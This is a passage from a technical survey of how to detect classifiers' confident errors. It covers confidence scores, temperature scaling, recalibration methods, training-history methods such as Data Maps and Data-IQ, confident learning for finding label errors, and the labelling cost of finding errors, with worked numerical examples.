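| Largest class probability | 88.3 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| Entropy | 87.9 | 76.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 85.7 | 76.9 | 85.1 | 81.3 |
| Energy score | 85.0 | 76.7 | 84.8 | 80.1 |
| Their own training method | 92.0 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 89.0 |

Among the four plain scores, the largest probability is best on two collections and within half a point of the best on the other two. The maximum logit and the energy score do far worse on three of the four collections. Liu and colleagues also tried five existing training methods, and none beat the largest probability on both AUROC and AURC across all four.

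Their own method did. It starts from an observation about how such models fail. Besides the combined prediction, the model makes one from the video alone and one from the motion alone. When the combined prediction is wrong, its confidence is more often lower than that of at least one of the two separate predictions. The method adds a penalty for any such shortfall during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max(0, c_1 - c) + \max(0, c_2 - c)\big)$$

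Here $c$ is the confidence of the combined prediction, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the confidences of the other two. Although the penalty trains away a warning sign, Liu and colleagues argue that the model can also reduce it by lowering $c_1$ or $c_2$, which discourages confident but wrong predictions from either input alone. The method also creates artificial failures by swapping some of the internal features of the video and the motion, and trains the model to assign these partly to an extra "outlier" class. On HMDB51, the penalty and the artificial failures each raised AUROC by about two points when used alone, and by nearly four when used together.

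After training, the method uses the usual confidence score, the largest class probability, so the gain came from changing the model rather than the score. The gain was limited, since a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the right predictions on HMDB51 still accepted 42% of the wrong ones from the specially trained model, compared with 52% from the standard model.

### Chest X-rays from a new hospital

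Chapagai and colleagues tested failure detection under harder conditions. They trained two image models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then evaluated them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each X-ray, the models decided whether each of up to 12 findings, such as fluid or an enlarged heart, was present. Depending on the model and the site, 47% to 66% of the findings the models reported were false alarms.

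The best general-purpose warning was again a simple one, the distance between the model's output and its decision threshold for that finding. Its AUROC for separating true reports from false ones was between 0.61 and 0.69, much lower than for the action clips. It was still useful. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one model's reports reduced the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%, though that remains high.

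Chapagai and colleagues ran each X-ray and its mirror image through the model and measured how much the two probabilities differed. For one model at Stanford, this disagreement separated right from wrong predictions about as well as the distance to the threshold did, with an AUROC of 0.616 compared with 0.607. In the other five combinations of model and site, the distance did better.

The study's main purpose was to test heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Checking whether a heatmap highlighted something outside the chest was nearly useless for spotting mistakes at the training hospital. The share of the heatmap inside the chest, adjusted for the chest's size in the image, had AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.52. A false alarm usually arises because something in the chest looks like disease, so its heatmap looks as plausible as that of a correct report.

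Adding the heatmap measure to a learned score could even make the score worse. For one model at the training hospital, reports with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong, so the learned score gave them lower confidence. In Hanoi, such reports were less often wrong, and including the heatmap measure lowered AUROC by 0.023. Any learned confidence score carries this risk, because a pattern that distinguishes mistakes at one site may not do so at another.

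The thresholds failed to transfer for a different reason: the scores had shifted relative to them, although the order of the scores was still useful. One model detected 42% of the cases of fluid in the lungs (edema) at the training hospital but under 1% at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford patients with edema above those without it 83% of the time. Adjusting the scores or the threshold can correct this kind of shift but not a bad ranking.

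### One temperature for every prediction

The most common adjustment is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before applying softmax:

$$\hat{P}_T = \max_k \; \text{softmax}(z/T)_k$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence scores and one below 1 raises them. The developer usually chooses the temperature that minimizes the average negative log probability of the true classes in a labelled sample. The predicted class never changes, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one the largest.

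With two classes the ranking never changes either. Let $d$ be the gap between the larger logit and the smaller one. The confidence score is then

$$\hat{P}_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

and a larger gap means a higher score whatever the temperature. If the six predictions from the start of this section come from a two-class model, a temperature of 2 changes their scores like this:

| | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong |
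|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| After | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

At a threshold of 0.9, there were four confident predictions, one of them wrong. After recalibration, there is only one, and it is right. Raising the threshold on the original scores to 0.988 would have had the same effect. To accept four predictions again, the user has to lower the threshold to 0.75, which brings back the same wrong prediction. Recalibration leaves AUROC at 0.75 and AURC at 0.186.

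Temperature scaling is still useful when the threshold comes from costs, because the rule in the last section needs scores that behave like probabilities, and scaling can bring them closer to that. In a two-class model, however, it cannot improve how well the scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones.

With three or more classes a temperature can change the order, because the score then depends on the gaps to all the other classes. Take two predictions:

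| | Logits | Score at $T = 1$ | Score at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 6, 0 | 0.952 | 0.810 |
| B | 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | 0.787 |

B has the higher score at first, but A overtakes it as the temperature rises. Raising the temperature moves probability towards the unlikely classes, and only one rival class gains much in A, while two do in B. At very low temperatures the order depends only on the gap between the first and second classes, and at very high ones on the gap between the first class and the average. These changes don't depend on whether a prediction is right, so reordering may move mistakes up or down.

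Recalibration may do little to lower the error rate among confident predictions. *Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that reads computer logs, which are records of system activity, and chooses among described options. In one test, with 130 classes, the model had to name the attack technique behind a log entry. On 178 entries from kinds of log that it had not trained on, 70 predictions had a score of at least 0.9, and 26 of these (37%) were wrong. After recalibration by temperature scaling, only 18 predictions scored that high, and 6 of them (33%) were wrong. Confident errors fell by about three-quarters, mainly because the model made fewer confident predictions.

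### Low calibration error beside confident misses

Log monitoring is a good place to study confident errors because faults are rare and a missed one may cause serious damage. A detector classifies each stretch of log as normal or anomalous. If it confidently labels a fault as normal, nobody is alerted to check it, as they would be with a false alarm.

In *Too Sure to Be Safe*, Li, Wang and Lu (2026) examined five such detectors on logs from four supercomputers. They compared the average confidence of wrong predictions with ordinary calibration error. In one experiment, they varied the size of a small network whose accuracy was always above 99.9%. As the network grew, calibration error stayed extremely small, but the average confidence of wrong predictions rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99.

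The two results are compatible because calibration error is an average over all predictions, so a small number of mistakes hardly affects it. Calibration error and average confidence on errors can even move in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues gave a detector 30 log entries at a time instead of 5, calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.17 while average confidence on errors fell from 0.98 to 0.90.

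A model can be highly confident in its errors and still rank them below its correct predictions. If every wrong prediction scored 0.95 and every right one 0.999, a threshold of 0.99 would separate them perfectly. But the figures mean that a reviewer who used a conventional threshold such as 0.9 would miss many of these detectors' mistakes.

After temperature scaling, average confidence on errors remained above 0.9 in 18 of the 20 combinations of detector and data set, and it was higher than before in 8. A fitted temperature below 1 can cause such an increase because it raises every score. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained detectors did little better. On three of the four data sets, average confidence on errors was still above 0.9 with averaging in 14 of 15 combinations.

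Betthauser and colleagues counted the confident errors directly. They tested Lev-3B on 115,013 sessions from HDFS, a file storage system whose logs they had kept out of its training. They counted a prediction as confident at a score of 0.9 or more:

| | Before temperature scaling | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Coverage | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Confident predictions | 113,021 | 110,757 |
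| Confident misses | 2,105 | 1,912 |
| Confident false alarms | 84 | 1 |
| Confident error rate | 1.94% | 1.73% |

Almost all the confident errors are missed faults. The calibration error and the confident error rate still look acceptable because normal sessions vastly outnumber faulty ones. Temperature scaling moved 2,264 predictions from confident to uncertain, of which 276 were wrong. It removed nearly all the confident false alarms because their scores were only a little above 0.9, but most of the confidently missed faults had much higher scores. A team that reviewed every uncertain session after the adjustment would check 4,256 sessions and still miss 1,912 faults that the model had confidently called normal.

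Other models may fail in the opposite way. Jev, which also chooses among described options, was confident about only 6.7% of the same sessions when it had no examples to learn from. It was wrong in 86% of those confident predictions, and nearly all of these mistakes were false alarms.

### Lowering only the suspicious scores

Changing which errors are confident in a two-class task takes something that one temperature for all predictions does not have, a reason to treat two predictions with the same score differently. Li and colleagues look for one in the detector's internal representation of each input. Their method, LoRD, works in four steps:

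1. Separate the labelled examples that the detector called normal from those it called anomalous.
2. For each of these two groups, train a small network to compress and then reconstruct the internal representations of the correctly classified examples.
3. Apply the network for the predicted class to each new prediction. A poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unlike the detector's past successes with that class.
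4. Move the scores of poorly reconstructed inputs to or towards a value just above 0.5, move those of well-reconstructed inputs to or towards 1, and leave the rest alone.

On three of the data sets, this brought average confidence on errors down to between 0.50 and 0.70. But that measure doesn't show how many correct predictions the method also made uncertain. The last step adds another risk because it gives a score of exactly 1 to any "normal" prediction with a good enough reconstruction, so a fault that closely resembles normal activity would look even safer than before.

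Krishnan and Tickoo tried to build the distinction into training with the help of AvU, their measure from the last section. A network cannot learn from AvU directly, because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly and counts change in jumps. Krishnan and Tickoo therefore replaced each count with a sum of weights. For a prediction with confidence $p$ and entropy $u$ (here not scaled to end at 1), the weights are:

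| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | $p\,(1 - \tanh u)$ | $p \tanh u$ |
| Wrong | $(1 - p)(1 - \tanh u)$ | $(1 - p) \tanh u$ |

The function $\tanh$ turns the entropy into a number between 0 and 1. With $n$ now standing for these sums, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AvUC}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{n_{AU} + n_{IC}}{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}\right)$$

where A and I mean accurate and inaccurate, and C and U mean certain and uncertain. For the first few passes through the data, training uses only the ordinary loss. The method then sets the entropy threshold halfway between the average for right predictions and the average for wrong ones, and adds the new loss with a weight of 3.

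Krishnan and Tickoo tested the loss on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. They applied it mainly to a Bayesian network, which learns a range of plausible values for each of its weights and averages over them. At the worst level on ImageNet, average calibration error was 0.194 for an ordinary network, 0.160 for the same network with temperature scaling, 0.119 for the Bayesian network, 0.088 for an ensemble of ordinary networks, and 0.054 for the Bayesian network with the new loss.

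These are gains in calibration, and their effect on confident errors is less clear. Krishnan and Tickoo judged the uncertainty itself by comparing models on the chance that a prediction made with certainty is right and the chance that a wrong prediction is uncertain. Neither measure depends on how many right predictions became uncertain, so a model might improve on both simply by being uncertain more often.

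The weights also have a flaw, because the factor $1 - p$ is close to zero for the worst mistakes, those with $p$ close to 1. With two classes, a wrong prediction at 0.99 adds only about 0.009 to the sum for confident errors, while one at 0.80 adds 0.11 if it still counts as certain. Lowering the score of a confident error therefore increases this part of the loss until the prediction crosses into the uncertain group. The combined loss can still work because the ordinary loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, but the new term gives little direct help with them.

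Krishnan and Tickoo also offer a version for trained models. It chooses a single temperature that minimises the new loss. For a two-class model, this temperature, like any other, cannot change the ranking.

### Dual recalibration and its price

Gharoun and colleagues leave the trained network alone and use similar images to guess which predictions are wrong. They set aside two labelled samples, one for finding similar images and one for fitting the adjustments. The procedure, which they call dual calibration, goes as follows:

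1. Find the 20 images in the first sample whose internal features are closest to those of the new image.
2. For each of the 20, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. This is large where the model did badly.
3. Take a value $q$ near the top of these 20 numbers, and list every class to which the model gives the new image a probability of at least $1 - q$.
4. If the list contains only the predicted class, treat the prediction as probably right. Otherwise treat it as probably wrong.
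5. Adjust the two groups differently.

Suppose the model gives a new image a probability of 0.96 for "fish" and 0.04 for "reptile". If it did well on the similar images, $q$ might be 0.3. Only "fish" reaches the threshold of $1 - q = 0.7$, so the prediction is probably right. If it failed badly on a few of them, $q$ might be 0.97. Both classes then exceed the threshold of 0.03, so the prediction is suspect even though its score is still 0.96.

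For the probably right group, Gharoun and colleagues use isotonic regression. This standard method replaces the scores with the success rates seen in labelled data, under the condition that a higher score may never turn into a lower one. For the probably wrong group, they fit the scores to a target that mixes each probability $p$ with an even spread over all $C$ classes:

$$\tilde{p} = \beta p + \frac{1 - \beta}{C}$$

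With 20 classes and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a probability of 0.96 becomes 0.505. They describe this step as isotonic regression too, but the target already rises steadily with $p$, so the fit can only reproduce the formula. The step doesn't use the true labels and only shrinks every score in the group by a chosen amount.

The method did most when the grouping had something to work with. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, sorted into 20 broad classes, it produced these results with one of two pretrained networks. The columns and the entropy threshold work as in the CIFAR-10 table in the last section:

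| Method and entropy threshold | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Uncertain, right | Uncertain, wrong | Confident error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration, 0.4 | 54.3 | 4.3 | 24.5 | 16.9 | 7.3% |
| Isotonic regression, 0.4 | 63.0 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 9.6% |
| Dual recalibration, 0.4 | 50.5 | 2.4 | 28.3 | 18.9 | 4.5% |
| Isotonic regression, 0.3 | 52.3 | 3.2 | 26.7 | 17.8 | 5.8% |

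Ordinary isotonic regression reduced calibration error from 0.097 to 0.020 but increased confident errors from 4.3% to 6.7%. The original scores were too low on average, so correcting them put more predictions, both right and wrong, above the threshold. Better calibration can therefore increase confident errors when the threshold stays the same.

Dual recalibration reduced confident errors to 2.4%, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.065. Compared with isotonic regression at the same threshold, it removed 4.3 percentage points of confident errors and made another 12.3 points of correct predictions uncertain, which means nearly three extra correct predictions to check for each confident error avoided.

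The method marked 47% of predictions as probably wrong, but 62% of these were right, which is a major drawback. Gharoun and colleagues present such figures as the accuracy of the grouping, but they must be the share of correct predictions in each group, because the figures for the two groups average out to the model's overall accuracy. The grouping is still informative, since the 47% included about 85% of all the mistakes. With all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the method was much less selective, marking 73% of predictions as probably wrong when 58% of those were right. On CIFAR-10 with the other network, it marked under 2%, and confident errors fell only from 2.8% to 2.6%.

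A stricter threshold achieves much of the same effect without any grouping. Isotonic regression at 0.3 has 3.2% confident errors and marks slightly fewer correct predictions as uncertain than dual recalibration at 0.4 (last row of the table). For a fairer comparison, each method can use whichever threshold among 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 is cheapest under the last section's costs of £50 for an uncaught error and £5 for a check. Isotonic regression then costs £3.50 per prediction and dual recalibration £3.43, about 2% less.

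## Grouping examples by the model's behaviour during training

The scores described so far mostly come from finished models. But many models learn in stages, and developers can save a copy, called a checkpoint, at each stage. Running every checkpoint on the same training example gives a history of the model's predictions for it. Training examples already have labels, so this requires no new ones.

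Examples can be grouped by the probability that each checkpoint gives to the true class. With two classes, a probability of 0.05 for the true class means a confidence of 0.95 in the wrong one. If the true-class probability for an example stays near 0.05 throughout training, the model keeps getting that example wrong with high confidence.

### Data Maps

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, reduced this history to two numbers. Let $p_e$ be the probability of the true class after epoch $e$ (one full pass through the training data), and let $E$ be the number of epochs. The two numbers are the mean and the standard deviation, which they call variability:

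$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} (p_e - \bar{p})^2}$$

A Data Map plots every example by these two numbers. Most examples have a high mean and low variability, and Swayamdipta and colleagues call these easy to learn. Hard-to-learn examples have a low mean and low variability, because the model almost never gets them right. Ambiguous examples have high variability, because their probabilities keep rising and falling.

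The regions have no fixed borders, so Swayamdipta and colleagues selected examples by rank. One of their data sets was WinoGrande, about 40,000 sentences, each with a gap to fill with one of two given words. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, on only the one-third of these sentences with the highest variability. It scored 87.6% on a separate test set, compared with 86.0% after training on all the sentences. On WinoGrande's own validation questions it did slightly worse, at 78.7% compared with 79.7%.

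### Uncertainty from the model and from the data

In *Data-IQ*, Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022) argued that variability is the wrong measure of ambiguity. They worked with patient records, where two people with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. Their method separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model and can be reduced with more training data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and can be reduced only with more informative features.

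To separate the two, imagine picking a checkpoint at random and then drawing a class according to its predicted probabilities. Let $\tilde{Y}$ be 1 if the draw gives the true class and 0 otherwise. At checkpoint $e$, $\tilde{Y}$ has mean $p_e$ and variance $p_e(1-p_e)$. By the law of total variance, the overall variance is the variance of the means plus the mean of the variances:

$$v = \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e - \bar{p})^2}_{\text{epistemic, } v_{\text{ep}}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(1-p_e)}_{\text{aleatoric, } v_{\text{al}}}$$

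The epistemic part is the square of the variability in Data Maps. The two parts add up to $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, so for a given mean, one falls as the other rises.

Data-IQ then sorts the training examples by their mean and their aleatoric uncertainty:

$$\text{group} = \begin{cases} \text{Easy} & \text{if } \bar{p} \geq 0.75 \text{ and } v_{\text{al}} \text{ is below the median} \\ \text{Hard} & \text{if } \bar{p} \leq 0.25 \text{ and } v_{\text{al}} \text{ is below the median} \\ \text{Ambiguous} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

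The thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25 are defaults that users can change. Here are four invented examples from a data set whose median aleatoric uncertainty is 0.12:

| True-class probability during training | Mean | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Data-IQ group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | Easy |
| Always 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | Hard |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | Ambiguous |
| Alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | Ambiguous |

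The two methods disagree on the third example. Its probability stays at 0.5 throughout training, so its variability is zero and Data Maps ranks it as the least ambiguous example possible, yet its aleatoric uncertainty is the highest possible. Both methods classify the last example as ambiguous. Data Maps does so because its variability is 0.4, and Data-IQ does so because its mean probability meets neither threshold, although its aleatoric uncertainty is low.

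Seedat and colleagues also describe a version of Data Maps that uses epistemic uncertainty in their own rule. With the default thresholds, that version would also classify the third example as Ambiguous, again because of its mean. The disagreement is therefore about the ranking by variability, which Swayamdipta and colleagues used to select their training examples.

The difference matters most when training is short. An easy example may start near 0.5 and climb to 0.95, so it has higher variability than one that stays at 0.5. Seedat and colleagues saw this in a network that reached its best validation result after about 10 epochs. The Data Map took its expected shape only when they kept training until the network overfitted.

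In a two-class task, the model is confidently wrong, on average, about Hard examples. With many classes it may not be, because when the true class has a probability of 0.2, the other 0.8 can be spread over many classes. The finished model may also classify a Hard example correctly. If the example's true-class probability is 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 over five epochs, the network has memorised the label by the end, but the mean is only 0.20. The groups therefore differ from the three-way division of test predictions, which uses only the final scores.

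### Results on patient records

Seedat and colleagues tested Data-IQ on four medical tasks. Three were to predict death, among Brazilian patients with Covid-19, people with prostate cancer, and seriously ill hospital patients. The fourth was to classify recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspect or pathological. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary model. The last two columns show how similarly four types of model ranked the same examples, where 1 means identically:

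| | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, Ambiguous | Accuracy, the rest | Agreement on aleatoric uncertainty | Agreement on variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | 72.9% | 62.9% | 83.2% | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Prostate cancer | 83.7% | 74.0% | 93.5% | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Seriously ill | 73.4% | 62.1% | 85.8% | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Fetal heart rate | 76.8% | 57.5% | 97.0% | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The four types were a neural network and three programs that build decision trees one after another. Data-IQ works with any model trained in stages, and each added tree can serve as a checkpoint.

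The higher agreement is useful to anyone who wants to describe the data rather than one particular model. Part of the agreement follows from how aleatoric uncertainty is calculated. When the probabilities change little during training, aleatoric uncertainty is almost equal to $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, so models that agree on the mean probability will also agree on aleatoric uncertainty. Data Maps also records the mean, but this comparison used only its measure of variability.

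The size of the Ambiguous group is of little use for comparing data sets, because the median in the rule puts at least half of the training examples in that group regardless of the data. The accuracies in the table imply that the group held 50% to 52% of the cases in every task. Seedat and colleagues also compare synthetic data sets by their share of Easy examples, which they report to be as high as 70%. These figures must come from a different cut-off, since the published rule limits Easy and Hard together to half of the examples.

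High aleatoric uncertainty can come from the model as well as the data. Seedat and colleagues retrained the models with a method that focuses on the group with the highest loss. Accuracy on the Ambiguous cases rose by no more than 0.4 percentage points in the three mortality tasks, as expected if the features were insufficient. For fetal heart rate, it rose from 57.5% to 70.1% with the same features, so the model caused much of that uncertainty.

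The two methods also led to opposite advice about training data. Swayamdipta and colleagues got good results by keeping the ambiguous sentences. Seedat and colleagues trained on prostate patients from one country and tested on patients from another, and accuracy improved as they removed Ambiguous patients, although removing too many from a larger training set could do harm. The two methods define "ambiguous" differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. A probability that swings widely suggests the model can still learn something from the example, while one stuck at 0.5 suggests the features don't determine the answer.

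### Hard cases that look like Easy ones

In the medical data, the Easy group consisted mainly of severely ill patients who died and mildly ill patients who survived. The Hard group consisted mainly of mildly ill patients who died and severely ill patients who survived.

A new patient has no outcome yet, so nobody can compute the true-class probability. Seedat and colleagues instead used a program called UMAP to arrange the training patients so that those with similar features lie close together, then looked for the training patient nearest to the new one. This can identify Ambiguous patients, who have a region of their own, but it cannot reliably identify Hard patients, who are scattered among the Easy ones because the two groups have much the same recorded features.

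This limits any search that relies on similar features. Suppose 100 mildly ill patients have nearly identical records, and 95 survive and 5 die. A good model predicts survival for all of them with a score of 0.95, which makes the 5 deaths confident errors. Checking the patients most similar to one of these errors will uncover another only about 5% of the time, no more often than picking from the 100 at random. White dogs are easier to find this way, because the colour that misleads the model also makes them similar to one another, so the neighbours of one white dog will mostly be white dogs.

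Many search algorithms rely on the features to identify confident errors. This approach suits blind spots, but not outcomes that look random given the features. An outcome may look random only because the records are incomplete. For example, a missing blood test might distinguish the patients who die from those who survive.

Another limit of training histories is that they cover only the examples in the training set. A few white dogs in that set may show up as Hard, but if it contains none, as in the experiment with cats and black dogs, the histories can't reveal the problem.

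### Label errors among the confident errors

Seedat and colleagues also applied Data-IQ to film reviews, where the Hard group contained a different kind of example. One review in the group begins "this is a great movie" but is labelled negative. The model's prediction was probably right and the label wrong.

Even a few wrong labels can make up a large share of the confident errors. If 1% of the labels for the invented classifier's 8,000 confident predictions are wrong, and the model predicted the true class in nearly all of those 80 cases, then wrong labels account for about half of its 160 confident errors. This share grows as the model becomes more accurate, because the model makes fewer mistakes of its own while the number of wrong labels stays the same.

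Real test sets can contain more wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, had people check them, and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. At that rate, 264 of the 8,000 labels would be wrong, more than the 160 confident errors. So the model would have to match many of the wrong labels, and those predictions would count as confident and correct.

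This happens on a large scale in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a review of every document, which found about 10.5% of the labels wrong. Yet the best published model has an error rate of only 1.2% against the original labels. If the test labels are wrong as often as the rest, the model must be matching the wrong label on roughly 9% of the test documents. One reason may be that about 35% of the test documents have an identical or nearly identical copy in the training set, possibly with the same wrong label.

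Larson and Leach's figures for a simpler model, a linear classifier that uses text and image features, show both effects. The classifier misclassified 6.9% of the 40,000 test documents, or about 2,760. Excluding the 4,720 documents whose labels the review found faulty left about 1,130 errors, so 59% of its apparent errors involved a faulty label. On the other 3,090 or so documents with faulty labels, its predictions matched the labels and were counted as correct. These figures cover all errors, not only confident ones.

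### Confident learning

The best-known method for finding wrong labels is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out as follows:

1. Split the data into parts, usually four. Predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model has seen the labels it is used to check.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all the examples that carry its label. This is the threshold for the class.
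3. Assign each example to a class whose threshold it reaches. If it reaches several, choose the one with the highest probability. If it reaches none, leave it out.
4. Count the examples in a matrix of given labels against estimated true labels. Those off the diagonal are suspected label errors.

Take eight invented photographs:

| Photograph | Given label | Probability of dog | Probability of cat | Estimated label |
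|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | dog |
| 2 | dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | dog |
| 3 | dog | 0.85 | 0.15 | dog |
| 4 | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | cat |
| 5 | cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | cat |
| 6 | cat | 0.30 | 0.70 | cat |
| 7 | cat | 0.65 | 0.35 | none |
| 8 | cat | 0.75 | 0.25 | dog |

The threshold for "dog" is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, which is 0.70. The threshold for "cat" is 0.55. The matrix is:

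| | Estimated dog | Estimated cat |
|---|---|---|
| Given dog | 3 | 1 |
| Given cat | 1 | 2 |

The method flags photographs 4 and 8. A simpler rule that flags every disagreement would also flag photograph 7, which the method leaves out because its "dog" probability of 0.65 is below the average for that class. Separate thresholds for each class help when a model usually gives one class higher probabilities than another.

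To estimate the overall error rate, the method scales up each row so that it sums to the number of photographs with that label. The "cat" row becomes 1.33 and 2.67, and the estimate is (1 + 1.33) / 8 = 29%.

The matrix can also reveal faults in the list of classes. In ImageNet, its largest off-diagonal count was 645 pictures labelled "projectile" that the method assigned to "missile". It also pointed to two separate classes both called "maillot".

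Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds exactly the wrong labels under certain conditions. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. A photo of a dog may be more likely to get the label "fox" than "bathtub", but a photo of an unusual dog must be no more likely to get a wrong label than a photo of a typical one. Human labellers probably break this condition often, because unusual examples are harder for them too.

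### How often flagged labels are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues had people check a random sample of 500 flagged ImageNet labels, and 58% had some problem. The problems included plain errors, pictures with several objects, and overlapping classes. In a test on CIFAR-10, they deliberately changed 20% of the labels. The standard version of the method found 86% of the changed labels, and 67% of the labels it flagged had been changed.

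Recent results on CIFAR-10 are better. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested confident learning on labels with human mistakes and on labels changed at random. Between 92% and 97% of the labels the method flagged were wrong, and its estimates of the number of wrong labels ranged from 70% to 101% of the true number. A plausible reason for the improvement is that a better model makes fewer mistakes.

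Wrong labels are harder to find when they follow a pattern. If labellers consistently make the same mistake, a model can learn it from three parts of the data and repeat it on the fourth, so its prediction matches the wrong label. This may have happened with RVL-CDIP, where the linear classifier's predictions matched about two-thirds of the faulty labels in the test set.

Training histories can also be used to find wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels, retrained the model, and fitted a simple classifier to recognise the flipped examples by their low mean probability. When they applied it to the original labels, it flagged only 31 of the 40,000 WinoGrande examples. On SNLI, a set of about 500,000 sentence pairs, a similar classifier flagged 15,000.

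Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. Among flagged examples, 67% in WinoGrande and 76% in SNLI were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% and 4% of unflagged examples. In SNLI, this implies that the classifier found about 11,400 doubtful examples and missed about 19,400 (4% of the 485,000 unflagged). The sample was small, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that most doubtful labels went unflagged.

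Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many such methods on images and tables. Each method could flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, and they measured how many wrong labels it missed. No method was best everywhere. The most reliable one averages the probabilities over all epochs, as Data Maps does, and then compares the labelled class with its strongest rival:

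$$\text{suspicion} = \log(\text{highest average of any other class}) - \log(\text{average of the labelled class})$$

Suppose the labelled class has an average probability of 0.3 in a task with ten classes. If one other class has the remaining 0.7, the result is 0.85 and the label is suspect. If the other nine classes share the 0.7 equally, the result is −1.35, because the labelled class is still the most probable. Data Maps treats the two cases alike because it uses only the 0.3. With two classes, both methods produce the same ranking.

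### Mistaking a blind spot for bad labels

All these methods treat a strong disagreement between model and label as evidence that the label is wrong, but a blind spot produces the same disagreement when the label is right. Photograph 4 in the example might show a cat mislabelled as a dog or a correctly labelled white dog.

Northcutt and colleagues ran into this problem with Amazon reviews. Their model represented each review by averaging the features of its words, which works poorly for sarcasm. One of the most strongly flagged labels was a one-star rating for a review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The rating was surely right, and the model had missed the sarcasm.

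Deleting such examples makes the problem worse. If photograph 4 shows a white dog, deleting it leaves the next model with one fewer white dog to train on. If a developer also deletes white dogs from the test set, the confident errors disappear from the test results, but the model will still make them once it is deployed.

In *Data filtering methods for training language models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) removed the examples that confident learning flagged in three collections of Russian text and retrained the model. One collection, RuCoLA, contains sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable Russian. The method flagged 1,567 of its 8,524 training sentences, and 1,289 of these had the label "unacceptable", the rarer class. Removing all 1,567 lowered the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.66 to 0.63. Removing the same number at random lowered it to 0.61,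 so the flagged sentences were less useful than average but still worth keeping. The method may have flagged them because the model is poor at recognising unacceptable sentences.

In TERRa, a set of 2,337 sentence pairs, the method flagged 35% of the labels, which Shevchenko and Bruches take as a sign of many labelling errors. But the model's F1 score on this two-class task was only 0.64. If a model is wrong about a third of the time, its predictions will differ from about a third of the labels even if every label is right. Removing the flagged pairs raised the score slightly, to 0.66, while removing random pairs lowered it to 0.52. The flagged pairs were therefore unhelpful for training, but a person would have to reread them to find out how many have wrong labels.

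## What it costs to find confident errors by labelling

Unlike training examples, new inputs don't come with labels. To find a model's confident errors on them, someone has to get true labels from an oracle, the usual name for the person or process that supplies them. The label budget is the number of labels an organisation can afford. Searching for confident errors uses it up quickly, because most confident predictions are right.

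### Labels per error

Suppose a share $r$ of the confident predictions is wrong and a reviewer checks them in random order. Each check has a chance $r$ of finding an error, so the first error takes $1/r$ checks on average. The invented classifier is wrong on 2% of its confident predictions, so the reviewer needs to label an average of 50 to find one error.

Bad luck is common, though. The chance that $n$ labels contain no error is $(1-r)^n$, which is still 36% after 50 labels. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the reviewer needs

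$$(1-r)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

The approximation works for small $r$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-r)$ is about $-r$. With a large supply of predictions, the numbers are:

| Share of predictions that are wrong | Labels to find one, on average | Labels for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the night photographs) | 2.5 | 6 |
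| 2% (all confident predictions) | 50 | 150 |
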